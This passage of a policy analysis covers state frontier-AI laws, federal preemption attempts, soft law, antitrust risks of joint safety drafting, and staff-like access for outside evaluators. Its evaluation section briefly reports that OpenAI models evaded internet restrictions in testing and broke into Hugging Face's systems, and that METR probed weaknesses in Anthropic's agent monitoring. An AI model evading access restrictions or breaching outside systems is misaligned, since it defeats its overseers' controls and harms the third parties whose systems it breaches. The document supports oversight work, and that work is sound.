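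The template has also become stricter as it has spread. California dropped audit requirements in September 2025, and Illinois enacted them ten months later. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois kept the 72-hour limit. This is some evidence against the fear that a weak first law blocks stronger ones. However, requirements that would have stopped a release have failed every time, in SB 1047 and in New York's first bill.

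The critics are right that the acts leave safety measures to the companies, but the acts do not "lock in" those measures. Anthropic's February 2026 revision shows that a company can weaken its framework while complying with the law. The acts require companies to have a framework, publish it and explain changes to it. This gives regulators, journalists and injured people a text to hold a company to, and a later legislature could add minimum standards.

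### Federal efforts to override the state acts

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to block state AI laws. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. According to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), Republicans were circulating similar language again in November. That language did not pass either, and President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in December. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, argued when he signed SB 315 in July 2026 that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

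The most developed proposal to override the state acts on frontier AI is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, probably including all three acts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

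In exchange, the draft would require two audits a year of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires one audit a year, and California and New York require none, so the federal audit rule could be stricter for these four companies. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

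Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but saw no quick way to pass a law. Congress does not seem to have passed any override by early December 2026. The Justice Department had not intervened against any of the three acts by the summer. The New York and Illinois acts are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

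The states have prepared for a federal law. California's and New York's acts let officials designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and a company that follows those rules meets the state's reporting duty. Illinois can accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. If Congress passed a law that required such audits and did not override state laws, developers might be able to satisfy Illinois's act by complying with the federal law alone.

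## The case for and against writing frontier AI norms early

California, New York and Illinois took their central requirement for frontier AI, the safety framework, from documents that companies had written for themselves. The record gives some support to the idea that people who want something different in the next statute should publish their own text before legislators need one. But drafting early also has drawbacks, and it can be illegal for competing companies to draft together.

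### The argument for drafting early

A committee with a few months to write a bill on an unfamiliar technology will look for existing wording, as California's legislature probably did when it put two of SVAMC's rules for arbitrators into SB 574. According to Marchant, a 2018 House of Lords report called for an AI code of conduct "with a degree of urgency" and added that the code could later provide the basis for a statute.

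Rules also get harder to introduce as people come to depend on what the rules would restrict. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and policy scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can steer it easily but does not know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. The American Arbitration Association, for example, lobbied for changes to SB 574 just after launching its AI arbitrator, a product it would not have had to defend two years earlier.

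Collingridge's argument is also a warning to early drafters, because they write when they know least. He advised favoring decisions that people can correct later.

The best evidence that early text shapes law is distinctive wording that appears in a statute and in no rival source, or a legislator's own account of where the wording came from. Wording that makes no sense in its new setting is also useful evidence, such as California's rule on lawyers' public content, which came from a standard for judges. Evidence against would include legislatures that had a suitable text and ignored it. The State Bar of California published its guidance five months before SVAMC's final version, yet it contributed very little wording to the same act. Being early was not enough. SVAMC had written short rules that a drafter could copy, while the Bar had written a chart of explanations.

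A stronger test would start from all the early texts and count how many became binding. Studying only the ones that did will make early drafting look more effective than it is.

### What surveys of AI soft law found

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University summarise their scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists on a subject. They identified 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and labelled them using up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies had created 36%, and alliances of governments, companies and non-profits another 21%.

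Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure overstates enforcement, because it includes internal arrangements such as committees and indicators. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will "certainly" abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest.

The survey cannot show how often soft law later hardens, because it records what each programme contained but not what happened to it afterwards. It also ends in 2019, before chatbots came into wide use and before any of the statutes on frontier AI. A missing enforcement mechanism does not predict that a text will stay soft, since SVAMC's guidelines had no penalties either. Someone could extend the work by searching recent statutes and court rules for wording from the 634 programmes, to estimate what share of them made it into binding law.

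Anna Jobin of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society found that AI ethics guidelines around the world were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen told Tech Monitor that the agreement covers values that have technical solutions, and that guidelines often neglect problems that don't, such as the displacement of workers. This agreement is of limited use to a legislator, who has to decide what a particular person must do.

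### Early text goes out of date

Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for technology that develops faster than regulators can respond. Defenders of soft law point out that its drafters can revise it quickly, but once a legislature copies the text, the old wording binds people until the legislature acts again.

Rules on outside evaluation of AI models have already had this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to conduct model evaluations. A year later, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's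 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, but its point about timing is sound. The State Bar of California's proposed comments, which leave out agentic AI, could age the same way.

Drafters can reduce the problem by putting the purpose in the rule and the method in an annex that a named body may update. New York's new office for frontier AI could do this through its regulations. This is politically difficult because a power to update rules is also a power to tighten them, and California's legislators removed a narrower power to update rules from SB 53.

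### Weak text can displace stronger law

Companies may publish principles so that legislators see less need to act. Angela Daly, who teaches law and technology at Strathclyde University, told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to look active and "fend off regulation".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, can be suspected of being a substitute for regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding,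 in which case it would be a first draft of regulation.

The state acts support the objection only in part. Illinois added audits to the template, but no state has a rule that could stop a release. A weak text can also help critics, because they can hold a company to it. For example, outsiders could judge OpenAI's later arrangements with evaluators against a public promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

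### Drafters may serve themselves

Most people who know enough to write good rules for frontier AI work for the developers or hope to evaluate them. Developers benefit from light duties, and evaluators benefit from a law that requires evaluators. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 18, 2026). The signers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the chief executive of Transluce, an evaluator that began a pilot at OpenAI two months later.

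People with an interest in a rule can still write a good one, and excluding them all would exclude most of the expertise. It is more useful to check whether the text also restrains its drafters. The letter does fairly well on this test because it bars evaluators from doing other significant business with the companies they assess and from accepting payment that depends on their findings, so some evaluators would lose work.

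Drafters should also publish early versions and the objections to them. Because SVAMC did so, readers can trace how its disclosure rule became weaker. Outsiders cannot trace such changes when a company and an evaluator negotiate their terms in private.

### Antitrust limits on joint drafting

Competitors who write rules together risk breaking antitrust law, even if they are professionals. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house in Fairfax County needed a lawyer to examine the title. The first lawyer they asked quoted the fee on the county bar association's minimum-fee schedule, which was 1% of the property's value. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The county bar called its schedule advisory, but the State Bar had issued ethics opinions indicating that lawyers who habitually charged less might face discipline.

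The US Supreme Court held that the minimum fees were price fixing and that the "learned professions" had no exemption from antitrust law. The State Bar's status as a state agency for some purposes did not protect it, because the state had never required minimum fees. Soft law can therefore be illegal because people follow it.

A safety motive is not in itself a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

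Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centres on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort.

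The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. The hardest thing to prove will probably be an agreement, since four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. If the plaintiffs can prove one, the engineers' case suggests that the companies could not defend it simply by arguing that slower development is safer.

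Most safety norms carry much less antitrust risk than an agreed slowdown. A standard on evaluators' access does not set prices or limit what anyone sells, so a court would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. The risk would rise if competitors agreed to delay releases until evaluators had finished, or to use only certain evaluators. Companies can lower the risk by leaving the drafting to an outside body, deciding separately whether to adopt the result, and asking a legislature to require it. *Goldfarb* suggests that official encouragement does not shield an agreement from antitrust law, so a voluntary White House accord would probably give much less protection than a statute.

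### Staff-like access for outside evaluators

Early drafting could now matter for the proposal that outside evaluators should have roughly the same access as a developer's own staff. METR, the non-profit that advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy when it was called ARC Evals, carried out the first trial in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved.

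In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, and Altman followed. Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

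| Text | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum, September | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties | Evaluators have full editorial control; companies may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons such as security and privacy |
| Anthropic, October | "Employee-like" access for METR | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
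| OpenAI, November | Some of the resources that its own researchers use, depending on the assessment | Assessors publish reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Six METR employees work at Anthropic using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo also has a team of six at OpenAI, for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however,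 disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR's recent work shows both the value and the limits of deep access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have made that judgement. However, a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this redaction.

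A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic would not provide the full report, because the redacted information could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### How the access norm could become binding

Outside testers' access to Anthropic and OpenAI already rests on agreements, which the companies chose to make. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that the two organisations are too close socially. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

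The norm would be firmer if an organization the companies depended on required it. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of leading journals, which require authors to show that they followed agreed standards for stem cell research. For AI developers, an insurer or a government customer might similarly require compliance with AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' terms that the Forum's letter recommends. But a developer could decline the contract, and confidential contracts would make it hard for the public to check what a company had agreed to.

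Court rules hardly fit frontier AI norms, because courts make rules only for people who appear before them. The closest equivalent is a settlement in which a developer that had broken the law accepted an independent monitor. The order could describe the monitor's access in detail, but it would bind only that company, and only after the harm had occurred.

Nuclear plants hold licences that a regulator can make conditional on access, but frontier AI developers do not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to give its resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Legislators could copy this wording, which is very close to what Amodei promised. But the inspectors work for the government, and the plant does not choose them. A statute that copied the wording but let developers pick their own evaluators would lose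 much of what makes the nuclear rule work.

A person injured by an AI system could argue in a negligence suit that a careful developer would have let outsiders examine its internal controls, and cite Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. The argument would become stronger as more companies hosted evaluators. A jury would decide whether the developer had acted reasonably overall, and the details about redactions and staff interviews would matter little. Litigation could also make companies less willing to host evaluators, whose reports might become evidence against them. Charnock and colleagues list legal exposure among developers' concerns and recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legally required disclosures.

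The quickest way to make evaluators' access binding by statute needs no new act. If a developer wrote that access into its safety framework, California's SB 53 would require it to comply, although it could later amend the framework. Illinois could go further by specifying staff-like access in its existing audit duty, which covers compliance with the state's act and does not mention working inside the company. Congress might instead start from the White House accord. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", which a company could satisfy by hiring a firm to test a finished model. The text most accessible to federal legislators is therefore weaker than what two of the signatories have promised.

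### Drafting choices

"Employee-like" needs a definition before anyone copies it, because a new sales employee and the head of safety research have very different access. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the access of staff who carry out similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. "Independent" also needs a definition. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The developer's opinion should not determine whether a company in that position counts as independent. Definitions can also be too narrow, and this may prove true of California's arbitrator rules, which cover only generative AI.

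The duty should fall on someone a regulator can reach. The Forum's letter addresses most of its conditions to companies, which suits a statute, but does not specify who inside the company must respond to a finding. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for responding, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board and eventually to a government body. A statute should also give evaluators duties as well as access, because if they were not required to report a serious danger, they could stay silent to keep their relationship with the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

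Review dates should apply to the parts of a norm that will become outdated. Rules on how often evaluators report and which systems they examine will probably look wrong within two years, so a regulator could revisit them annually. An expiry date for the whole duty would be riskier, because developers could escape it by waiting for a legislature that failed to renew it.

Finally, drafters should expect legislators to take sentences and leave the surrounding document behind, as California's did with the arbitration guidelines. Limits that matter should therefore be in the same sentence as the duty they protect. A clause on access might read:

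> A large frontier developer shall give each independent evaluator the access to models, systems, records and staff that its own employees have when they assess catastrophic risk, and shall not redact the evaluator's report except to protect trade secrets, personal data or security, in which case it shall give the unredacted report to the Attorney General.

A legislator could still delete the second half, but only deliberately. The last part addresses what happened in November. Under it, Anthropic could still have kept its research methods from competitors, but a public official would have seen the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Developers would probably resist this part most, because secrets held by a government office can leak. A drafter who expected to lose this part could prepare a fallback that lets evaluators state publicly whether a redaction affects their conclusions, as METR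 already can.
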